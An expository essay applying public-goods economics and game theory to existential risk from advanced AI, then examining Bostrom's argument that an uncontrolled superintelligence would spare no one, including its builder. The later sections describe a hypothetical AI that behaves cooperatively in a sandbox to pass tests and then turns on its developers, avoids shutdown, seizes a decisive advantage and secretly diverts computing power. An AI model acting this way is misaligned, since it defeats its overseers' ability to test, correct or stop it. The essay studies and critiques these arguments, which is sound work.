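# Non-excludable existential risk from advanced AI, and when it makes safety a public-good problem

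## What it means for a risk to be non-excludable

A risk is non-excludable when no one can escape its harm, whether by buying protection, avoiding the activity that causes it, or controlling that activity. People writing about artificial intelligence apply the term to the risk from *advanced AI*, meaning systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. They claim that if such a system went catastrophically wrong, the company or state that built it would suffer along with everyone else. The harm they have in mind is usually *existential*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

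The argument that AI safety is a public good starts from the premise that the harm would spare nobody. Every actor (every company or state that decides how fast to develop advanced AI and how much to spend on safety) would then want protection from the harm but prefer that others pay for it. The argument concludes that safety is a public good, that the market supplies too little of it, and that treaties, regulation or joint funding must make up the shortfall. Most of these steps use a term from economics or game theory in its technical sense, and some need conditions that the premise does not guarantee.

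### Goods, bads and free-riding

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are excludable and whether they are rival. A good is *excludable* if its supplier can stop people who have not paid from benefiting from it, and *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: food | Club good: cable television |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish stocks | Public good: national defence |

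National defence is the standard example of a public good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses it too. One resident's protection doesn't reduce her neighbour's, and she can't stop him from benefiting. Fish in the open sea are also non-excludable, since it is just as hard to keep others from catching them, but a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the rest.

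Textbooks tend to cite the economist Paul Samuelson for this scheme, but according to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, he supplied half of it. His short 1954 paper defined collective consumption goods by non-rivalry: one person's consumption means "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), instead used non-excludability, the "infeasibility of excluding potential consumers of the good". He credited that test to the economist Richard Musgrave. In 1969 Musgrave became the first to require both properties, and the four-way table followed in 1973.

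Non-rivalry and non-excludability cause different problems. Admitting one more user to a non-rival good costs nothing, so any price that turns someone away is wasteful, but a price of zero raises no money to supply the good. If a good is non-excludable, the supplier cannot charge for it at all.

Non-excludability invites *free-riding*, which means contributing too little to a shared benefit because one enjoys it whoever pays. Musgrave described the mechanism in a 1939 footnote. When many people pay for a service that they all use, any one of them can gain by paying less, without noticeably shrinking the service or provoking the others. If everyone does the same, the service declines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if others provide too little, one person's payment will not make up the shortfall, and if they provide enough, that person already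 has the benefit.

This argument depends on there being many beneficiaries. In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary article on his own theory, Olson distinguished large groups, in which no individual's effort can secure the good, from small ones. A small group can use selective incentives (rewards or penalties aimed at individual members) to keep members contributing, and its smaller members typically exploit the larger ones. The few companies at the frontier of AI may resemble such a group more than a nation of taxpayers, in which case the most pessimistic version of the prediction would not apply to them.

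A *public bad* is the harmful counterpart of a public good. It reaches everyone in an area, as air pollution does, and one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's. Whoever causes it bears only part of the harm and therefore causes too much of it. The economist Vilfredo Pareto, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's free-rider entry, made the general point that when everyone else refrains from a harmful act, the one person who goes ahead gains far more than he loses as a member of the community.

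### Two senses of "non-excludable"

A good is non-excludable when nobody can keep a person from benefiting from it, but when the term is applied to a bad, it means that a person cannot escape the harm. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* describes the counterpart of excludability for a public bad as whether protection from its effects is possible. In this sense, polio became "excludable" once there was a vaccine.

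For anything that prevents the harm, the second sense implies the first. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and strikes either everybody or nobody. Each person's chance of suffering it is then also *p*. If someone pays for a precaution that cuts *p* from, say, 10% to 8%, everyone's chance falls to 8%, including that of people who paid nothing. The supplier could keep a non-payer's chance at 10% while the others' fell to 8% only if the catastrophe could strike him and miss them, which the assumption rules out. The precaution is non-rival for the same reason, since one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's.

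The derivation applies only to the lower probability of catastrophe. A safety researcher's labour is still as rival and excludable as any other labour. People may also value the same reduction in probability differently. For example, an actor that expects to gain enormously if things go well may care less about a reduction of two percentage points than a bystander does.

A benefit can be non-excludable even when people can escape the harm it prevents. A family can protect itself from polio with a vaccine. If a country eradicates the virus, it cannot keep that benefit from families who never helped, but a vaccinated family has less reason to pay for eradication. Evidence that safety work benefits payers and non-payers alike therefore does not show that an actor is exposed to the harm. Exposure needs its own evidence, because it gives the actor a selfish reason to want the work done.

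Both senses depend on what people can do at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's free-rider entry describes exclusion as a problem of technology, not logic. For example, cable gave television companies a way to shut out viewers who did not pay. Similarly, a vaccine gives people a way to avoid a harm. Calling a future risk non-excludable therefore means predicting that nobody will have a comparable way to avoid it when the time comes.

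### How the idea reached the study of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applied this vocabulary to existential risk. It defined such a risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and listed badly programmed superintelligence as a candidate. Because existential risks are "a menace for everybody", Bostrom wrote, reductions in them "are global public goods", which the market may undersupply.

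He concluded that there should ideally be an international framework that shares the costs fairly or, if fairness proves impossible, at least some system that brings the amount of risk reduction close to the optimum. He also worried that, even with the costs shared, a ban on a dangerous technology might add little safety if most countries adopted it but a few continued developing the technology, and that strategic bargaining could defeat a treaty even where every party would gain if all of them signed.

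Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* kept the classification and went further, arguing that there is a moral case for ranking the reduction of existential risk strictly above any other global public good. That case rests in large part on the welfare of future generations. Free-riding depends on what present actors want for themselves, so we cannot infer from the moral ranking how much of the good they will supply.

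The inference derived above, from "a menace for everybody" to "public good", is sound when the catastrophe is extinction, because extinction spares no one. It may not hold for the second half of Bostrom's definition, which covers the curtailment of humanity's potential. A loss to humankind need not harm every person, since a small group that took permanent control of the world and ran it for its own benefit would plausibly curtail humanity's potential without harming itself.

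Protection against an existential risk can also be excludable. A contributor to an online discussion titled *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* gave the example of survival shelters. A government might spend taxes on places for a chosen few so that humanity survives a catastrophe. Such shelters reduce existential risk, but most taxpayers get no personal benefit from them. A risk can therefore be existential without being non-excludable, so calling it both makes two separate claims.

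Some recent work openly asserts that the risk from advanced AI is both existential and non-excludable. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures (current version from late November), Dasdan (2026) writes of advanced AI: "We assume such systems pose non-excludable existential risks", at least if developers neglect safety. Dasdan is right to call this an assumption, since the definition of an existential risk does not guarantee that the risk is non-excludable.

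### Four terms from game theory

Whether a harm that spares nobody creates a public-good problem depends on what each party gains and loses by its choices, as a simple example from outside AI shows.

Two households live in a narrow valley, and each can heat with clean fuel or cheap coal. Burning coal saves a household 3 units of money. The smoke from either household's coal costs both households 4 units each, and neither can avoid it. The table gives the first household's payoff and then the second's, relative to both using clean fuel.

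| | Second burns clean fuel | Second burns coal |
|---|---|---|
| **First burns clean fuel** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **First burns coal** | −1, −4 | −5, −5 |

A *dominant choice* is best for an actor whatever the others do. Clean fuel is dominant here because it gives the first household 0 instead of −1 if the second burns clean fuel, and −4 instead of −5 if the second burns coal. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. In this valley, the only equilibrium is for both households to burn clean fuel. There is no dilemma, even though nobody can escape the smoke.

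Now let the smoke be milder, so that each coal fire costs each household 2.

| | Second burns clean fuel | Second burns coal |
|---|---|---|
| **First burns clean fuel** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **First burns coal** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Burning coal is now the dominant choice, because 1 beats 0 and −1 beats −2. Both households burn it and end up at −1, although each would get 0 if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the form Dasdan uses, two inequalities define it: each actor does better by defecting (here, burning coal) whatever the others do, and every actor prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

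With *n* households, a saving of *g* for whoever burns coal and a cost of *h* to every household from each fire, the first inequality requires *g* > *h* and the second *g* < *nh*. The dilemma therefore exists only when

*h* < *g* < *nh*.

Pareto's remark is the left-hand inequality in words. With *g* = 3 and two households, a cost of 2 satisfies both conditions. A cost of 4 violates the first, and a cost of 1 violates the second, since burning coal is then worth it even when both households do it. The dilemma appears when the cost of the smoke falls from 4 to 2, so the size of an AI catastrophe does not by itself imply a failure of cooperation.

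Not every prisoner's dilemma involves a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding illustrates the game with an ordinary trade. One person has a car and another has $5,000. Both would like to swap, but each would rather end up with the car and the money.

In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each actor prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to cooperate. David Hume gave an example in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, he observed, because each sees that his own failure would mean "the abandoning the whole project". Suppose each man loses 1 by working, a dry meadow is worth 3 to each, and one man working alone achieves nothing.

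| | Second drains | Second stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **First drains** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **First stays at home** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both men drain the meadow and one in which neither does. Neither man can gain by leaving the work to the other, so they will fail to drain it only if one doubts that the other will do his part. A bank run is similar, in that depositors withdraw when they expect others to. Dasdan notes that deposit insurance removes the run equilibrium up to the insured limit.

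Hume thought that a thousand people could not drain a shared meadow. The plan would be too hard to coordinate, and each person would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest, since in so large a group one person's absence would not stop the project. Draining the same meadow can therefore be an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much one person's choice affects whether the project succeeds.

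### Questions to settle before calling AI safety a public-good problem

1. Which good is it? Participants in *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* could not agree. One compared the reduction of existential risk to a lighthouse, which any number of ships can use. Another took risky behaviour to be the resource: society will put up with only so much of it, so one actor's share leaves less for the rest. They were classifying different things.
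2. Does anyone escape the harm? Money, distance and control of the system are the obvious routes.
3. How far can one actor change the probability of catastrophe by its own choice?
4. Is an actor's gain from going ahead larger than its own expected loss, and is the gain from everyone's going ahead smaller than the loss each would then bear?
5. Would every actor prefer general restraint to a general race, including the one that expects to win?
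6. Would an actor still want to race if it were confident that the others would hold back? If so, the prisoner's dilemma is the better model, provided that it also prefers general restraint to a general race. If not, the problem may be one of assurance.
7. Do the actors believe in the risk? The households in the valley can see the smoke. People who disagree about whether a danger is real will hardly agree on a penalty for ignoring it.
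8. Could the actors observe and enforce a bargain? Within a country, voters can decide that everyone must pay, and that decision removes the chance to free-ride. States have no government above them with the same power.

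## Deciding which part of AI safety is the public good

Only some of the things people call "AI safety" are public goods. The term can mean that no catastrophe happens. It can also mean the research, tests and rules meant to prevent one, the staff and computers used for that work, or a chatbot that gives customers reliable answers.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: computing power and staff time spent on safety | Club goods: unpublished techniques, secret tests, the reliability of a paid product |
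| **Non-excludable** | Common goods: published test questions, which wear out | Public goods: the absence of a catastrophe, published research, published standards |

The absence of a catastrophe is non-excludable because the harm is. Nothing else in the table is non-excludable for this reason.

A paper on training safer models becomes non-excludable when someone chooses to publish it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists knowledge as a public good, alongside national defence, but a company can keep what it knows secret. A 2025 LessWrong post, *on closed door ai safety research*, cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The post suggests that laboratories may hold back some safety results for commercial advantage, though it attributes most unpublished work to more ordinary reasons, such as the time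 it takes to write a paper.

Published safety research may well be undersupplied. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the standard economic reasons: exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay them. But that argument would apply equally to basic research on batteries, so it does not depend on the premise that an AI catastrophe would spare nobody.

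Tests are harder to classify. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classes a good benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) as a public good once it becomes a public standard, since one group's use doesn't prevent another's. However, published questions can end up in the data developers use to train their models, which makes the scores misleading for everyone. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust to control training data and suggests that the trust could prevent this by holding important test data separately. A secret test stays reliable for longer, but its owner decides who may use it.

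Any number of companies can follow a written standard without using it up, but whoever certifies compliance can refuse a certificate. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to create a standards body without government oversight. They are reportedly modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American securities brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Such a body could publish its standards for anyone to follow and still reserve its approval for members.

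Computing power and staff are private goods. A chip running a safety test cannot train a product at the same time. Reliability is a club good because a developer can improve a model for all its customers at once and refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay.

### The good and the tools for providing it

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) lists seven answers to what the public good is. The paper is from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other organisations. Four of the answers come from international statements and reports: safe and controllable AI systems, shared scientific knowledge, effective governance, and an equitable capacity to develop AI. Participants in a December 2024 workshop added human agency, collective safety expertise, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests.

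For each answer, the authors separate the good from the tools used to provide it. In climate policy, the good is a stable climate, and agreements to reduce emissions are a tool. AI safety might benefit everyone in the same way while depending on standards and other tools "that may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". They note that computing power, research funding and specialist staff are both excludable and rivalrous.

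This distinction is right, but the paper does not always keep to it. As evidence that technical safety is non-excludable, it says that technical standards "can be shared globally", and it makes a similar point about scientific knowledge, which "can be openly accessed". But a company that could share a technique could usually also withhold it.

Of the seven candidates, safe and controllable systems come closest to a good that is public because everyone would be harmed without it, if "safe" means free of catastrophes that would affect everyone. Human agency is a less clear case, because a small group that took control of the world would keep its own agency.

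Blomquist and colleagues also describe three challenges for cooperation:

- **Accountability.** If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that can do most about it may feel less pressure to act.
- **Entanglement.** Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so sharing the safety advance may spread the capability.
- **Equity.** Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to development, as some saw limits on emissions.

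All three concern who pays for the tools and who gets them, so they don't affect the claim about the outcome. They do affect what one should recommend based on it. For example, the paper suggests that calling safety a public good could discourage private research if companies expect to pay for it and then have to share the results.

### The Venice statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At their Venice meeting in September 2024, participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and concluded that the "global nature of these risks" makes it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good.

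The Venice scientists' wording suggests that they see the outcome as the public good, since they argue from the reach of the harm. Blomquist and colleagues instead interpret them as treating safety protocols and verification methods themselves as the good. The scientists recommend tools only after making their argument about harm: emergency agreements between states, a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before deployment, and international funds for independent research. One of their suggestions even relies on exclusion, since states could enforce the rules by making access to their markets conditional on compliance.

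An earlier statement by IDAIS (2023) called AI safety a global public good that deserved public and private investment, "with advances in safety shared widely". The call for sharing implies that someone could withhold those advances.

The scientists in Venice also asked states to cooperate on safety, separately from their competition over capabilities. States can do this only to the extent that researchers can separate safety from capabilities.

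### Club goods

A company that finds a way to make its models safer can use the technique itself, sell it, or trade it for other companies' techniques. Companies already make such trades. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement under which AI companies exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only Forum members take part. In June 2026 testimony, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

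Excluding companies that don't contribute can remove the incentive to free-ride. Suppose each of six companies can find one flaw at a cost of 1, and knowing about each flaw is worth 0.5 to every company. If all findings are public and the other five companies contribute, the sixth gets 2.5 by doing nothing and 3 − 1 = 2 by contributing, so it does nothing. If only contributors see the findings, it gets 2 by contributing and 0 by staying out, so it contributes.

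It is unclear how closely the Forum's agreement fits this model. Participation is voluntary, and the full text was not public in 2025, according to *on closed door ai safety research*, so outsiders could not check whether a member that shares nothing loses access.

Unlike cable television companies, Forum members can also endanger themselves by excluding outsiders. If an outsider's system could cause a catastrophe that spares nobody, members have some reason to give that outsider a useful technique rather than withhold it. In its later *Progress Update*, the Forum announced plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also plans to share some tools it considers too sensitive to publish.

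### Joint products

Some safety work both reduces risk and earns money, results that economists call *joint products*. The standard example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers intended it to align models with what people want, and it also helped make chatbots commercially successful.

Suppose that a piece of safety work costs a company *c*, brings in *b* through extra sales, and reduces a shared risk. The reduction is worth *s* to the company and *S* to all the actors together. If the sales are new ones and not taken from rivals, the company will skip work that is worth doing for the group only when

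*b* + *s* < *c* < *b* + *S*.

With *c* = 10, *s* = 3 and *S* = 30, the company skips the work if the work brings in no sales. Extra sales of 5 would not change that, since 5 + 3 is less than 10, but extra sales of 8 would, since 8 + 3 is 11. The company then does the work for its own profit, and everyone else gets the lower risk for free.

When a safer product wins sales from rivals, competition can produce more safety than the industry would choose collectively. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The firms bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes. They generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each firm's improvement comes partly at the others' expense. The supplier may invest too little,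 because its safety training benefits every firm but it has to bargain over fees and captures only part of the value. Safety can therefore be undersupplied even when the supplier can exclude firms that don't pay.

Joint products can also add risk. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which better tools for understanding a model's internal workings, for instance, might improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. They consider incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content easier to separate from capabilities than alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems. If greater capability drives sales, companies will have the most reason to fund the safety work that also speeds up development. *s* and *S* must then measure the reduction in risk minus any risk that the extra capability adds, and for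 some research the result could be negative.

Entanglement also makes rivals reluctant to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four research areas by the risk that cooperation would advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. Sharing tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a problem because the tests may contain information that a government wants to keep secret.

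### Would customers pay to prevent a catastrophe?

We can rely on commercial reliability only if the failures customers pay to avoid are the ones that matter. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that markets reward safe products only when customers can judge the danger and the company faces lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal penalties for the harm. They give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault. Buyers have a reason to pay for good brakes, but bad ones also endanger pedestrians, who are not party to the sale. An AI company's customers may also be unable to tell how dangerous its systems are.

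*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a related distinction between *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, and *social alignment*, which takes account of the system's effects on everyone else. Customers will pay for direct alignment but have much less reason to pay for social alignment.

A commenter on *on closed door ai safety research* applied this to extinction, arguing that a business that switches to a safer supplier pays the whole cost of switching, while all of humanity shares the benefit of a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. The post's author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap. A model that secretly diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks wastes its customer's money, and the same behaviour might be an early sign of something much worse.

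Both points seem right, but the overlap helps only with dangers that show up in ordinary use. An AI system that behaved well until it had a rare opportunity to do great harm would give its customers nothing to complain about beforehand. Tsoy's results don't address this case, because Tsoy's model covers common, low-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

### From the outcome to the measures

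Preventing a catastrophe that would harm everyone is a public good, and markets may undersupply it, but it doesn't follow, as is commonly assumed, that they undersupply every safety measure. National defence is a public good, but army boots are private goods, and manufacturers will make as many as a government orders. If an army has too few boots, it is because nobody has paid for enough of them. Similarly, if there were too little prevention of AI catastrophes, actors would be spending too little on some of the measures that reduce the risk. We still wouldn't know which ones, and companies might already be spending plenty on those that also please customers.

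Chan and colleagues call the safety of AI systems a public good, but only one of the two benefits they count as safety is non-excludable. By safe systems, they mean ones that people can steer and that inhibit clear misuse, such as political violence. They argue that safety is non-excludable because "one does not have to pay to benefit" from it. But a good is excludable if its supplier could exclude people, even if it is currently free. A museum with free entry, for example, could start selling tickets. A developer can refuse to serve a customer who wants a steerable model, so that benefit is excludable. Protection from misuse is non-excludable because a developer cannot prevent misuse only for those potential victims who have paid.

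Chan and colleagues then infer that developers will free-ride on data that makes models safer. This changes the beneficiaries from the public to rival developers, and the good from safe operation to data, which its owner can keep private. Rivals can free-ride on the data once someone publishes it, as Chan and colleagues want the trust to do. They also point out that developers can win market share by cutting corners on safety. That may well harm the public, but a company that does so need not be free-riding on anyone. They acknowledge that how far safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage depends on how customers respond to it, which needs more study.

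In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that robustness, meaning the ability of institutions to cope when prevention fails, "exhibits the classic structure of a public good" because its benefits are diffuse and its costs concentrated. Those two features don't make something a public good. Cable television has both, but it is a club good because providers can exclude people who don't pay. The conclusion may still hold for much of what Mengesha has in mind, but for a different reason, which is that a well-handled emergency protects even people who never paid for the preparations.

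### Writing the claim down

1. Name the outcome and the people it would harm. "AI safety" is too vague. "No AI system escapes human control and kills everyone" is something people can argue about.
2. Name one measure, who would pay for it, and how far it would reduce the risk after allowing for any capabilities it adds.
3. Say why people who don't pay would benefit. The reason might be that the harm is shared, or only that someone has published the results.
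4. Subtract what the payer gets back through sales, reputation or access to other companies' findings. Insurance and liability can change this figure.
5. Check that the payer's own benefit is still less than the cost, and that the benefit to all the actors together is more.

A claim in this form might read: "Uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, including its developers. A certain test would make this less likely without making any system more capable. Running the test costs each developer more than that developer would gain from the lower risk and any extra sales, but less than all developers together would gain. So developers who care only about their own gains will not run it without an agreement or a rule."

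## Checking Bostrom's argument that the builder would not be spared

Anyone who claims that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, including its developers, needs to explain how that could happen and why the developers would die too. Bostrom gave much of that explanation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the rest in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so it applies best to the most powerful systems that count as advanced AI.

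One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including one that gives no weight to people (orthogonality).
2. Whatever that goal was, the system would usually have reason to keep running, keep its goal and acquire resources (instrumental convergence).
3. It could behave well while it was weak, so its developers might not discover the problem in time (the treacherous turn).
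4. It could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it (decisive strategic advantage).
5. Its activities would then destroy what people everywhere need to live (global reach).
6. It would make no exception for its builder or owner (indifference to ownership).

If all of this happened, the builder would die with everyone else. The kind of system Bostrom describes implies global reach and indifference to ownership, though he does not state them as separate premises.

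*Orthogonality* means that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. These skills can serve any goal, so a system could plan brilliantly and pursue nothing except more digits of pi. He argues that this would be possible even if there were moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, since a superb planner might fail to grasp them. The thesis is only about which goals are possible, not which ones developers will actually produce.

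*Instrumental convergence* means that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The pi calculator will find more digits if nobody switches it off, nobody changes its goal and it gets more computers. Even a goal that looks easy to satisfy may not limit the resources a system uses. Bostrom imagines a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as the extra checks didn't interfere with any other goal it had.

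A *treacherous turn* is a switch from cooperation to open conflict once a system is strong enough to win. Suppose developers keep the pi calculator in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and will release it only if it proves cooperative. They would correct it if it misbehaved, so a system that understood its situation would cooperate. As it became more capable, it would get better at passing their tests. Once they could no longer correct it, it would have no reason to keep cooperating, so its excellent record would have been very weak evidence of how it would behave from then on.

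*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead that lets its holder dominate the world. Suppose the pi calculator learned to improve its own software, and within weeks went from matching the best human engineers to inventing weapons that everyone else would need decades to develop. No army or rival AI could then stop it.

### Why owning the system would not help

Most of these premises affect how likely the catastrophe is, not whether anyone could escape it. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe and *q* the probability that the builder suffers if it happens, so the builder's own risk is *pq*. A sceptic might persuade us to lower *p* from 10% to 1%, but if *q* is 1, the builder still cannot escape the harm if the catastrophe happens. If *p* stays at 10% and *q* is only 0.2, the builder's risk is 2%, and a catastrophe would probably harm others but spare the builder.

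The premises that make *q* high are that the system is indifferent to who owns it and that its reach is global. Bostrom remarks that people might be threats to a superintelligent system and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". This applies to the company's founders as much as to anyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. A system indifferent to ownership would likewise not spare people because they own it.

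Orthogonality doesn't guarantee this indifference, because a system that can have almost any goal can have one that protects only its builder. Developers train their systems to serve them, and some loyalty to the company could conceivably survive a training failure. This seems unlikely to save the builder, though. If a system used up the land, energy and atmosphere that people depend on, it would have to take deliberate steps to keep anyone alive. A developer who could reliably make it do so would have solved much of the problem of controlling it. The builder may even be in more danger than others, because Bostrom's system would have reason to eliminate potential threats, and the builder knows the system best and could build a rival.

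An AI system that is indifferent to people would harm only those within its reach. If an uncontrolled system wrecked one country and then stopped, its builder might suffer while foreign competitors did not. Bostrom expects a wider reach because basic resources such as matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. He describes a system that expands beyond the solar system using self-replicating spacecraft. Neither a bunker in New Zealand nor a colony on Mars would protect people from such a system.

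Some later work assumes that the builder would not be spared. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, and treats uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost" because it "threatens the developer and rival alike". That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it isn't additional evidence for the assumption.

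The argument applies only to systems that nobody controls. If the owner keeps control, the owner holds any decisive advantage and may use it against others while staying safe. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such an advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place itself. So even if a technology could dominate the world, its owner would not necessarily suffer too.

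### Does almost every goal give a reason to seize power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that defenders of instrumental convergence run together three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

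In his definition, Bostrom says that some things would help agents achieve their goals, "implying" that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might likewise decline to sacrifice humanity for power. Only the claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe supports Bostrom's argument, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established it.

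Defenders can answer that training may produce goals nobody intended. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad considers such examples too simple to tell us much about systems with a broad understanding of human values. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

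This exchange is weak evidence about what a system would do. Orthogonality allows a system to understand morality without acting on it, and a system waiting for an opportunity to act on harmful goals would give the same answer. But Thorstad is right that a few agents with badly chosen goals in simple games don't show that catastrophic goals are likely.

Another objection is that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI has no such history. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that the argument starts from the usefulness of power, not from an analogy with people. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that developers can try to prevent power-seeking, whereas evolution involved no such effort, and that preventing it may turn out not to be very hard.

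The best-known mathematical argument for instrumental convergence is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, the theorems show that keeping options open is better for most of the goals an agent might have. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 orders. In the other 18, the agent does better by avoiding it.

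Thorstad points out that an actual agent has one particular set of goals, so we may learn little from what it would do if its rewards were shuffled. He also turns the method against its conclusion by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Once there, the agent can never leave and can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. With ten Dreamland states and three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 orderings of the rewards. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous system. But if agents would stay out because they see that Dreamland is much like shutdown, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents do.

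Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version. He assumes an agent that chooses whatever best serves its goals on average, and that we know almost nothing about those goals. Under these assumptions, surviving is usually better for the agent than dying, and free information never hurts it. But he proves that no complete ranking of options by "power" can predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose, because agents with different goals want different kinds of power. An agent that is content with nearly any outcome mainly wants to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the few excellent ones more likely.

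Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can achieve its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, but rather little about agents in a world of many comparable powers. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that competition between agents of similar strength might substantially qualify his examples. So the premises are not independent, because if decisive strategic advantage is out of reach, we also have less reason to expect a system to try to seize power.

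### Could any system get that far ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build human-level AI would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level *N*, the leader can dominate a rival at level *N* − 1. But it may take a much longer lead, such as level 30 against level 15, and several things could prevent one:

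- Catching up may be easier than staying ahead, since a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs.
- Well-resourced states can steal a model outright. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3, too low to stop them.
- A state that expected to be dominated could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.
- Military strength may depend on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even with excellent designs.

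They accept that the question is open. AI that discovers better ways to train AI could produce rapid gains and a long lead if the returns to each improvement did not shrink too quickly.

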